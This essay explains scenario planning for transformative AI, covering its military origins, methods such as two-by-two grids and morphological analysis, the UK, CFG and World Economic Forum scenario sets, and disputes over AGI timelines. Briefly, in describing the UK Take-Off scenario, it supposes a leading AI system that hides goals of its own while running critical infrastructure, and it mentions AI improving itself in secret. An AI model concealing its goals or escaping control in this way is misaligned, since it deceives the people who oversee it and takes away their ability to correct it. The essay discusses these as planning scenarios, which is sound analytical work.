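# Scenario planning for transformative AI: describing a future with no known date to people who are not experts

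## Scenario planning, transformative AI and deep uncertainty

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without first deciding what will happen. Planners write several accounts of how events could go, detailed enough for an organisation to work out what it would do in each and find where its present plans fail. Military strategists developed the method in the 1950s, companies took it up in the 1960s, and governments and climate researchers followed. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and research groups have applied it to artificial intelligence. There is no agreement on the questions that matter most for planning in this area, such as when very capable systems will arrive, how they will affect people's work and who will control them.

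### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go, written to help people prepare for that possibility and not necessarily because anyone expects it. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that can later be scored for accuracy.

Suppose a family's mother is 78 and lives alone. A forecast would be "There is a 40 per cent chance that she will need daily care within three years." It can be checked after three years, and a person who makes many such forecasts builds up a track record. A scenario would be "She falls on the stairs in January, comes home from hospital unable to climb them, and her nearest child lives two hours away." Nobody in the family has to think it likely, but in talking it through they notice that the only bathroom is upstairs and that no one else has the authority to pay her bills.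 A second scenario, in which her memory fades slowly over eight years, raises different problems, mostly about money, but the problem of paying her bills comes up again. The family therefore has a good reason to sort out the bills now, whether or not either scenario comes true.

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions of "scenario" and counted their vocabulary to test scholars' decades-old complaint that no one can define the word. They found a good deal of agreement. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and forces outside the user's control, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. That last element was the least common, and many people use the word for a single story, so it helps to reserve "scenario set" for several contrasting scenarios that share underlying uncertainties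 and are used together.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, uses "plausible" in its usual sense. A plausible scenario is one that can happen, whether or not it is likely, and planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

An insurer could put reasonable odds on the mother's fall, because it has records of thousands of people like her. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can do this. Experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on how one event leads to the next, or even on which outcomes are possible. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. It argues that ordinary "predict-then-act" planning makes experts overconfident and leaves policies vulnerable to surprises. The alternative is to look for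 policies that work tolerably well across many futures, and to adjust them as information arrives.

In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Herman Kahn, the strategist who brought scenarios into planning, used gambling to explain the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. With fair dice or a horse race, a person can calculate or intuit credible odds. In the extreme case of the other kind, the observer does not know how many dice are in play, which horses are running, or even what counts as winning.

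AI comes close to that last condition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and the expected dates differ with them. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the review, and the researchers directed and checked the work. Other definitions require AI to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task, or to be able to automate AI research itself.

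Transformative AI is a different idea because it is defined by its effects, whatever the system's design. It means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some modellers quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A laboratory could have AGI for years before the world had transformative AI, if firms were slow to adopt it or regulators held it back. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

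### From war planning to AI

Kahn joined RAND in 1947, aged 25, as a mathematical physicist. He specialised in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of an event by playing it out many times with random numbers. His own example was playing a thousand games of solitaire and counting the wins, because nobody can work through every possible shuffle. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), an archival history, traces his interest in scenarios to his doubts about this kind of simulation. One wrong assumption at the start could spoil a million calculations, and a faster computer would not fix it. In a 1957 RAND survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated "statistical uncertainty", which mathematics could handle, from "real uncertainty", which came from people's differing assumptions and aims. Their examples included the different values people place on civilian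 and military lives.

By the late 1950s, RAND analysts were writing scenarios as plausible settings for thinking about future weapons and wars. The name came from the film business. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting.

*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines a scenario as an attempt to set out, step by step, imagined events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Kahn gave several reasons for writing scenarios. Filling in the details forces analysts to be specific. A story can cover psychology, economics and politics together rather than in separate studies. Scenarios also weaken what he called "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the future will be like the present even when everyone knows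 it won't. Finally, they can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. This was true of nuclear war, and it applies equally to AGI, since there are no past cases to study.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute, a think tank that began selling its work on the future to businesses in 1964. Companies paid between $5,000 and $25,000 to join, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first. By the end of the decade, Fosbrook writes, many corporate planners thought their forecasts did little more than extrapolate recent economic data, with no room for social or political upheaval. The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s.

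Climate researchers later used scenarios to describe possible paths of emissions and warming, and governments used them for long-range policy. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced a set that officials had built in 2023 and published in 2025. Departments had used the first set to test their policies. The office, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, updated the scenarios because AI capability, investment and geopolitics had changed so much in three years.

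### Three ways in which AI strains the method

Experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within a few years, while the median researcher in a large 2023 survey put a closely related milestone at 2047. Different definitions account for part of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. This disagreement makes it harder to build a set of scenarios. A planner for a port or a pension fund can usually pick a year, say 2040, and vary the state of the world in that year. With AI, the chosen year may fall before transformative AI arrives in one scenario and long after it in another, which leaves the two scenarios hardly comparable.

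The Government Office for Science holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away when people collect more data. This seems a little too strong for AI, since by 2029 people will know much more about 2030 than they do now. But ministers have to decide on courses, power stations and budgets before then.

AI may also speed up its own development. AI systems already help with the programming and experiments that go into building their successors. If better systems do more of this work, each improvement may come sooner than the last. Researchers call the path from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it "takeoff", and they disagree about how it would unfold. One camp expects fast but continuous progress over some years, with visible effects at each stage. Another thinks that a laboratory that automates its research could make years of progress in months or weeks, possibly before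 outsiders notice. A third expects hardware, data or the difficulty of the ideas to limit the pace, so that a decade or more might separate AI that can do all AI research from AI far beyond human ability.

Who is right matters a good deal for scenario planning. Planners normally expect to watch events, work out which scenario they seem to be in, and revise their plans. In a fast takeoff there may be no time for this, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that people might have to make the most consequential decisions before the evidence arrives. Scenarios of a fast takeoff are also harder to write. Writers can describe a world with somewhat better AI by extending what they see around them, but a world in which AI has done twenty years of research in one is much harder to describe in honest detail, and carry-over thinking is most tempting there.

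Publishing a prediction about AI can also change what investors, engineers and governments do, unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather. The usual precedent is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that the whole industry worked to. Gordon Moore called this sort of thing "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction can also help prevent what it describes. If a widely read scenario describes a disaster in 2029 and alarmed governments prevent it, the scenario will look like a bad forecast, even though it did more good than an accurate one could have done.

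The UK scenarios deal with part of this by leaving out any policy response from the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. This approach accounts for the UK government's response, but not for those of readers in Washington, Beijing or the AI companies, who may also act on what they read.

### What could happen, what will happen, what should happen

People write scenarios for different purposes, and much confusion comes from mistaking one kind for another. Spaniol and Rowland describe separate schools of scenario work, which aim at plausible, probable and preferred futures. Kahn had drawn a similar distinction between extrapolative scenarios, which project present trends forward, and normative ones, which start from a future that somebody wants to reach or avoid and work back to what could lead there.

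An exploratory set of scenarios describes what could happen. The clearest AI example is the UK's AI 2030 scenarios, which describe five futures, from one where progress slows to one where it accelerates rapidly, with no estimate of how likely each is.

A best-guess story is a forecast in narrative form. It describes what its authors think will happen, so readers can fairly hold them to it. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, describes in detail how the group expected a race between AI companies to unfold.

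A normative scenario describes what should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the July 2026 post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. They called the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it is "plausible enough to aim for".

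The group tells a story instead of giving a shorter list of policies because, it argues, most proposals for AI policy look sound until somebody tries to write down, step by step, a believable world in which they succeed. The writer then runs into side effects and missing steps. The group calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and says it is rare because few people want to apply it to their own favourite policy. The detail also helps critics. One reader who commented on the announcement could point to the exact assumption he doubted, that by 2028 political leaders would see AI the way the AI safety community does.

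*AI 2040* makes a conditional forecast as well as a normative case. The authors do not expect governments to carry out the plan, but they predict that if governments did, the results would be as the story describes. A reader can accept either the aim or the forecast without accepting the other.

Kahn thought some implausibility was acceptable in normative scenarios. An analyst might start from world government or total arms control and contrive a path to it, because the purpose was to focus discussion on something unlikely but very important. That seems fair for a discussion paper, but it is harder to justify in a plan that governments are meant to act on soon, which is presumably why the AI Futures Project puts so much weight on plausibility.

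### The objection that scenarios cannot be wrong

The main objection to exploratory scenario sets is that no outcome could refute them. If a set covers slow, steady and explosive progress and gives no odds, something in it will resemble whatever happens, so the match deserves no credit as a forecast. The Government Office for Science, for example, says that the real future will include elements of each of its five scenarios.

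A department with money for only one programme cannot prepare equally for five scenarios, so if they come without probabilities, someone has to estimate them, perhaps privately and perhaps badly. Climate researchers have argued for years about whether to provide probabilities. Many hold that the science does not support reliable ones for future emissions, while others answer that omitting them leads non-experts to make up worse ones.

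Kahn faced an early form of the objection from critics who thought scenarios were so unrealistic that they were misleading. He replied that nobody was using scenarios to predict, and that an unrealistic scenario was a fault in that scenario, not in the method. This reply is not enough on its own, because it would excuse any failure.

The better reply, and now the standard one, is that scenario planning is meant to help people prepare. Defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where nobody has prepared. On this view, a scenario should be judged by whether the people who worked through it found gaps in their plans and then acted on them, rather than by whether the story was accurate.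 The claim that scenario planning helps people prepare can therefore at least be tested.

The reply is a good one, but it does not remove probability altogether. Anyone who picks five scenarios and leaves out a thousand others has made a rough judgement about what is worth worrying about, and that judgement affects what people prepare for, even if none of the chosen scenarios is wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives an example from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the agency used, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that planners drew from them leaned towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

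## How a set of scenarios is built

A set of scenarios can focus heavily on one kind of future without anyone intending it, as the American emergency scenarios did with terrorism. Planners try to prevent this by building the set in stages. They choose a question and a date, list the forces that could affect the answer, and set aside those whose course is already fixed. They then describe the two extremes of each remaining uncertainty, combine them, remove contradictory combinations, and write up a few of the rest. Every stage involves judgement, but if the planners keep a record, a critic can find where they excluded a particular future.

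### From a question to a few uncertainties

The question determines which forces are relevant. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), written for company strategists, examines how AI and workers' skills could change jobs by 2030. The UK's Government Office for Science also looked ahead to 2030 but asked a much wider question, what AI could mean for any area of government policy, so it had to cover security and diplomacy as well as work.

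Planners next make a long list of driving forces. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25. These included whether most citizens would want to stop AI progress, whether half of Americans would believe AI was conscious, and whether China would move against Taiwan and cut off the supply of advanced chips.

Some forces hardly vary between futures, so planners include them in every scenario. The size of the workforce in 2030, for example, is fairly predictable because nearly everyone who will be working then is already an adult or a teenager. Every scenario in the UK set assumes some further progress in AI, and even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. A critical uncertainty, by contrast, is a force that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows.

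CFG cut its list of uncertainties from 25 to nine by looking at cause and effect. It dropped "upstream" ones, which matter mainly because they affect something else on the list. A global recession, for example, would leave AI developers short of money, making AI less likely to automate its own research. It also dropped "downstream" ones such as job loss, which it thought depended largely on how well AI systems work without supervision. CFG wanted the remaining uncertainties to be as independent of one another as possible, because combining the outcomes of two that always move together only adds futures that cannot happen.

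Planners then define the two ends of each uncertainty. CFG used yes-or-no tests, many with thresholds. Its test for powerful open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) is whether the public has access to at least one that took more than 10^27 calculations to train. The UK office described its extremes in words. At one end of its adoption scale, people and firms use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on what it may do alone. At the other end, AI is used throughout the economy and acts with considerable freedom. Thresholds are easier to check later, but they can be crude. For example, CFG's test for a narrow American lead over China puts leads of 11 and 13 months in different scenarios.

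### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is to pick the two that matter most and cross them in a two-by-two grid. The World Economic Forum, for example, crossed AI advancement (how fast AI's capability and autonomy grow) with workforce readiness (how many workers have the skills for an economy built around AI).

| | Limited readiness | Widespread readiness |
|---|---|---|
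| Exponential AI advancement | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment jumps | Supercharged Progress: many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly, often directing AI agents |
| Incremental AI advancement | Stalled Progress: gains go mainly to firms and regions with AI expertise, and routine jobs suffer | Co-Pilot Economy: AI mostly assists workers, and most industries change gradually |

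The grid is simple enough to redraw from memory, which matters if busy people are going to use it. Neighbouring scenarios are also meant to differ in only one respect, so comparing the two in the top row shows how much difference the Forum thinks skills would make if AI advanced quickly.

The writers still have to decide how the other uncertainties turn out. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. In the Co-Pilot Economy, an "AI bubble" bursts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*. Neither development follows from the two axes. The grid has no scenario for a strategist who wants to know what happens if AI advances quickly but stays expensive.

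A grid also keeps all four corners, whether or not each is believable. Supercharged Progress requires schools and training systems to change radically enough to prepare most workers by 2030, within five years of the report's publication. That seems very fast, and a planner free to drop a corner might have dropped this one or moved it to a later date.

Readers also have some control over the second axis. Scenarios normally describe forces outside the user's control, but a large employer can train its own staff. The grid is therefore partly an argument for training. That may be good advice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a neutral description of what might happen.

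### Morphological analysis

Two uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give four scenarios, three give eight, and five give 32, which is too many to write usefully or for most people to read. Morphological analysis reduces the number by listing every combination and removing those whose parts contradict each other.

The Government Office for Science used it alongside workshops in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The resulting report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), rests on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Taking the two ends of each uncertainty's range gave 2^5 = 32 combinations.

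The office then tested each outcome against every other. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, so there are 40 questions to answer, such as "Could AI be very capable and yet little used?" A single "no" removes every combination that contains that pairing, which is eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can still vary. After this stage 13 combinations remained. If the office worked only by pairs, at least three pairings must have failed, because two could have removed at most 16 of the 19 combinations that were dropped.

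Experts voted on the 13 candidates and chose the five they judged most diverse and informative. The office then wrote the stories, using intermediate values as well as extremes. Of the 25 published scores, which run from 1 to 5, 12 fall between the two ends.

Checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations saves more effort as the number of uncertainties grows. The 2026 update has six uncertainties with five levels each, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to check.

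### Testing one pair

Low adoption combined with mass job losses is a good pair to test because it sounds contradictory, but it takes some thought to work out why. At the bottom of the UK adoption scale, AI use is skewed towards certain tasks and sectors, and people place significant constraints on AI's autonomy. At the top of the scale for labour displacement (the loss of jobs or hours because AI does work that people did), AI replaces large numbers of workers and few new roles appear.

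Uneven use is not enough to rule the pair out. Suppose AI stays confined to industries that employ a tenth of all workers, and those industries cut half their staff. One worker in 20 would lose a job, which is comparable to a serious recession. But the bottom of the adoption scale also rules out AI that works alone. If a person has to check and approve most of what AI does, firms can cut some jobs but still need the people who check. Displacement at the very top of the scale seems to require AI that works without those people, so the pair is inconsistent.

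British jobs could still disappear even if few British firms adopted AI, because foreign firms that use it freely might take business from cautious British ones. Whether this counts as low adoption depends on whether the adoption scale refers to Britain or to the world, which its definition doesn't specify. A workshop that got this far would have to settle the point before going on, and would probably find that its members had been using "adoption" to mean different things.

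The reverse pair, high adoption with few job losses, passes easily because firms can use AI to produce more with the same staff. The Government Office for Science similarly holds that significant displacement would require higher adoption but would not necessarily follow from it, though it adds that even uneven adoption could eliminate many jobs. Its 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 3 for use. The office gave the scenario that replaced it a 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

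On a five-point scale, planners must also decide which pairs of ratings contradict each other. If they rule out only the lowest adoption with the highest displacement, they remove 625 of the 15,625 combinations, but if they rule out adoption of 1 or 2 with displacement of 4 or 5, they remove 2,500.

### The five UK scenarios of 2026

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because the office separated job losses from adoption after peer reviewers commented on the first set. The office revised the earlier scenarios, merging two and adding one with new themes, so the 2023 elimination and vote still shape the result. The update does not describe a new search through the 15,625 combinations.

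Two scenarios share the lowest score for capability. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good training data run short. AI writes nearly all software but still struggles with open-ended work, many organisations limit what it may do, and job losses fall mainly on junior and routine roles. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but open-weight models have almost caught up with the best private ones. Businesses can adopt AI cheaply, but so can criminals and hostile states, whose attacks generally outpace defences. The most exposed industries lay off many staff.

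In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. Shared standards among allies keep most systems safe. In Transformation Economy, most people rely on systems from two American companies, and firms replace remote workers in large numbers from 2029. Only half of those workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes overseas.

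Take-Off is the only scenario in the set with its level of AI capability. AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive work. The economy grows rapidly while unemployment rises above recession levels. The United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system hides goals of its own while running critical infrastructure.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
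|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. The report scores access in Slow Burn as 3 in the narrative but 2 in an annex comparing the old and new scenario sets. The 3 fits better because the narrative describes affordable AI and a narrowing gap between open and private models.

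A high score can be good or bad, since 5 for security means safe systems and 5 for displacement means mass job losses. This is easy to get wrong, and on the web version the Government Office for Science describes the chart for Augmented Growth as "comparatively weaker in Displacement", although low displacement is one of the best things about that future.

The pairs of scenarios with equal AI capability are the most useful feature of the set, because they show that capability alone does not determine what happens to jobs. They are less useful for identifying the other causes. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on all five of the other scales, so a reader cannot tell how much of the unemployment comes from market concentration, faster adoption or something else. A two-by-two grid isolates a single cause better but covers far fewer causes.

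### Scenarios that fork

CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. They came from the nine yes-or-no uncertainties, which allow 2^9 = 512 combinations, rather than from a two-by-two grid. Two questions summarize the scenarios for readers: whether progress is gradual or made fast by AI-automated research, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

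CFG discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think these futures unlikely, but it considered misuse more important for governments to prepare for. Their absence from the set is therefore not evidence that they are unlikely. CFG deserves credit for explaining this choice, although the code it prints beside the explanation is for the combination with misuse.

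Teams also disagree about which scenarios are plausible. CFG ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation. The UK's Open Frontier scenario comes close to what CFG ruled out, because AI progress slows but the United States and China still divide much of the world into rival spheres.

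The UK scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, while CFG tells branching stories year by year. The two endings of Plateau share a history until 2027, when the leading company bets on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the new system disappoints, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. In the second, the system works, a rival publishes a comparable model, and hackers remove the safeguards. Readers can see which event separated the two futures and ask what a government should have done before it.

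Outside reviewers also changed the stories. CFG consulted 20 experts and excluded people directly employed in the industry to keep commercial interests out. Its first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff between cautious powers was also credible, so CFG included both endings.

### What the choices leave out

The choice of axes limits what readers can see. The 2023 UK set had no separate scale for job losses, but the current one does. CFG dropped job losses as an axis because it treated them as a consequence of other things. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses four axes: whether governance is coordinated or fragmented, whether markets or governments drive research, whether capability grows exponentially or levels off, and whether AI automates work or assists it. None of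 the four covers whether people can keep AI under control, which decides how the UK's Take-Off scenario turns out.

A set of scenarios can also leave out combinations of scores on different axes, and these gaps are harder to notice. The Government Office for Science admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, and that this could be wrong if access, law or culture holds people back. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The 2023 set included a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. The office merged it into another scenario, Take-Off, and the set lost that combination. Very capable AI that is little used is plausible, and a department planning to save money through AI would want to consider it.

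The experts' vote has a different weakness. Thirteen candidates allow 1,287 sets of five, and people who vote for the most informative scenarios one by one may not end up with the most varied set. This seems to have happened in 2023, when two of the five winners were Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which the office later merged because they overlapped. Their scores on access, safety and use had been far apart, so the overlap was in their stories and a table of scores would not have revealed it. A vote for informative futures may also favour dramatic ones, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

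Leaving out action by the UK government makes the futures bleaker, as the Government Office for Science said of its first set. Most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require policy, so the office deliberately excluded any largely benign scenario. It conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible. Leaving out government action is reasonable for testing policies, but it makes the scenarios a poor basis for judging how worried to be. When the office commissioned research on public reactions to the scenarios, participants put safety ahead of capability. They were responding to five futures designed to be difficult, though they might have said the same anyway.

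Augmented Growth was meant to restore some balance, which it does partly by bending the rule. Its safety depends on standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. It also describes transformed public services, which are hard to imagine without decisions by ministers. CFG avoids the problem by making a binding international agreement on AI safety one of its nine uncertainties. Readers can then compare futures with and without such an agreement, though a department using the set has to work out how much of its own policy the scenarios already include.

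### Scenario sets generated by software

Building a set of scenarios by hand takes a long time, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and its researchers had to revise drafts as new Chinese models appeared. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that workshops also consider too few factors, usually produce only three to five stories, and are open to the biases of whoever attends. Several researchers have therefore tried to automate part of the work.

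Abdelwahed and colleagues use automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, rather than a language model. An analyst writes down the actors, what each wants and which events can follow from which. The program then finds the outcomes that these rules allow within a fixed number of events, and returns a storyline for each. The researchers tested it on wars among six countries, which make 15 pairs and so 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. They started from relations on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. The program produced eight scenarios in which five pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and all three appeared in the scenarios.

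Picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about once in 45 tries, so this result is better than chance. But an informed person would not have picked at random, and the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and rules. A second test, on shipping, found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea. It missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

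*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the workshop with a panel of specialists played by a language model. The panel agrees on the important factors, the states each could take and how they affect one another. A technique called cross-impact balance then finds combinations in which the factors support one another, which is stricter than requiring that they not contradict one another. The paper develops the method for scenarios of the transition to net-zero emissions. The method is much cheaper than assembling 70 people, but the simulated specialists all learned from the same training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have spent their careers in different fields.

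Prose is the easiest part to automate, but fluent prose can mislead. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), researchers gave experts a mix of human and machine-written scenarios, and the experts could not tell them apart. The models are old now, and newer ones write better. The more lasting finding is that the experts rated GPT-3.5's scenarios as more human-like than the ones people had written, even though those scenarios were often incomplete and got the worst ratings. GPT-4, the newest of the three models, used the narrowest vocabulary, so anyone who asks a model for five futures may get five fluent versions of much the same story.

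## How scenarios deal with an unknown arrival date

Most of the scenario sets described so far stop at or around 2030. Their writers had to pick some year because nobody can budget for an unspecified date. Surveys and forecasts are of limited help in choosing one, partly because people who give a date for AGI often mean different things by the term.

### A date for what?

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact, and it depends heavily on how the forecaster words that level. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the same survey's median for full automation of labour was 2116.

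The questions about tasks and occupations both told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. This doesn't fit Sarma and colleagues' claim that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the dates given for the two should be close. Most of the gap between them therefore seems to come from the wording. People may picture a list of chores when they read "task" and a surgeon when they read "occupation".

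The survey is now old. Opinion was already changing quickly when it was run, since a similar survey a year earlier had produced estimates of 2060 and 2164. More recent estimates still differ widely.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave the same 80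 per cent chance and a median date of 2047.

This puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, half of 80 per cent, though readers can easily mistake it for an even chance. By the same rough arithmetic, the chance reaches 50 per cent some time in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects AGI much sooner. In August 2026 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of November 2028, according to figures a reader quoted in a comment on the group's post. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. But its definition sets no limit on price, and its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Differences like these might explain a few years, but they can hardly explain a gap of more than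 two decades, so most of the disagreement must be about what will actually happen.

Some evidence suggests that the panel was too cautious about the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. This is only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late, because people can misjudge the next six months and still be right about the next 25 years.

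### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even people who agree on a definition need more than one date. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, people use it widely in products and workplaces. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between countries.

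One of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the "Automated Coder", belongs to the first stage. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require banks or hospitals to have such a system, so forecasting when the milestone will be reached is different from forecasting unemployment.

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long gap between the stages. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

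AI may spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months because users needed only a web browser, and sufficiently capable AI might help install itself. Some effects could come before wide deployment. A system that is very good at breaking into computers could do harm as soon as it exists if someone steals it or loses control of it. A security agency should therefore watch the date of the first stage, while the date of the third is more useful to an employment ministry.

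Forecasters do seem to expect a lag. Tetlock and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capability by 2030. They also expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, which is faster than the 2 per cent or so in typical medium-term forecasts but not transformative.

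### How long is the gap?

AI 2027 predicts a short gap between automated coding and superintelligence. In its story, AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence exists by the end of the year. The paper argues that AI able to do research can also clear away many of the obstacles to its own use. Eli Lifland, a co-author, expects faster progress after automated coding than the group's mathematical model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and produces hardware and AI that automates the wider economy.

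Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the gap between the invention of new AI methods and their widespread use to last decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were important enough to change most of life but did so gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. They expect it to be even slower where mistakes can kill. They also think large numbers of users are weak evidence of rapid adoption, since many people who have tried a chatbot do little of their work with it.

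The main question is whether adoption has to wait for people. AI may be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors could not, so electric motors may be a weaker precedent than they look. But a factory designed by AI would still need land, a grid connection and permission. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a guide for European decision-makers, puts the usual time between deciding on a data centre and opening it at two to four years. Public bodies often need another 12 to 24 months to buy a large IT system.

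In software the gap is already short. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, was earning money at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Courts and hospitals will probably not move as quickly, so a scenario that gives the whole economy a single gap is likely to be wrong for many industries, whichever side is right about the average.

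The two groups have since set out some of their shared views in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, by which they mean AI much more capable than what existed when they wrote. They also agree that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, but that it would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. Both groups want governments to build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and think it would be bad if AI began rapidly improving itself in secret.

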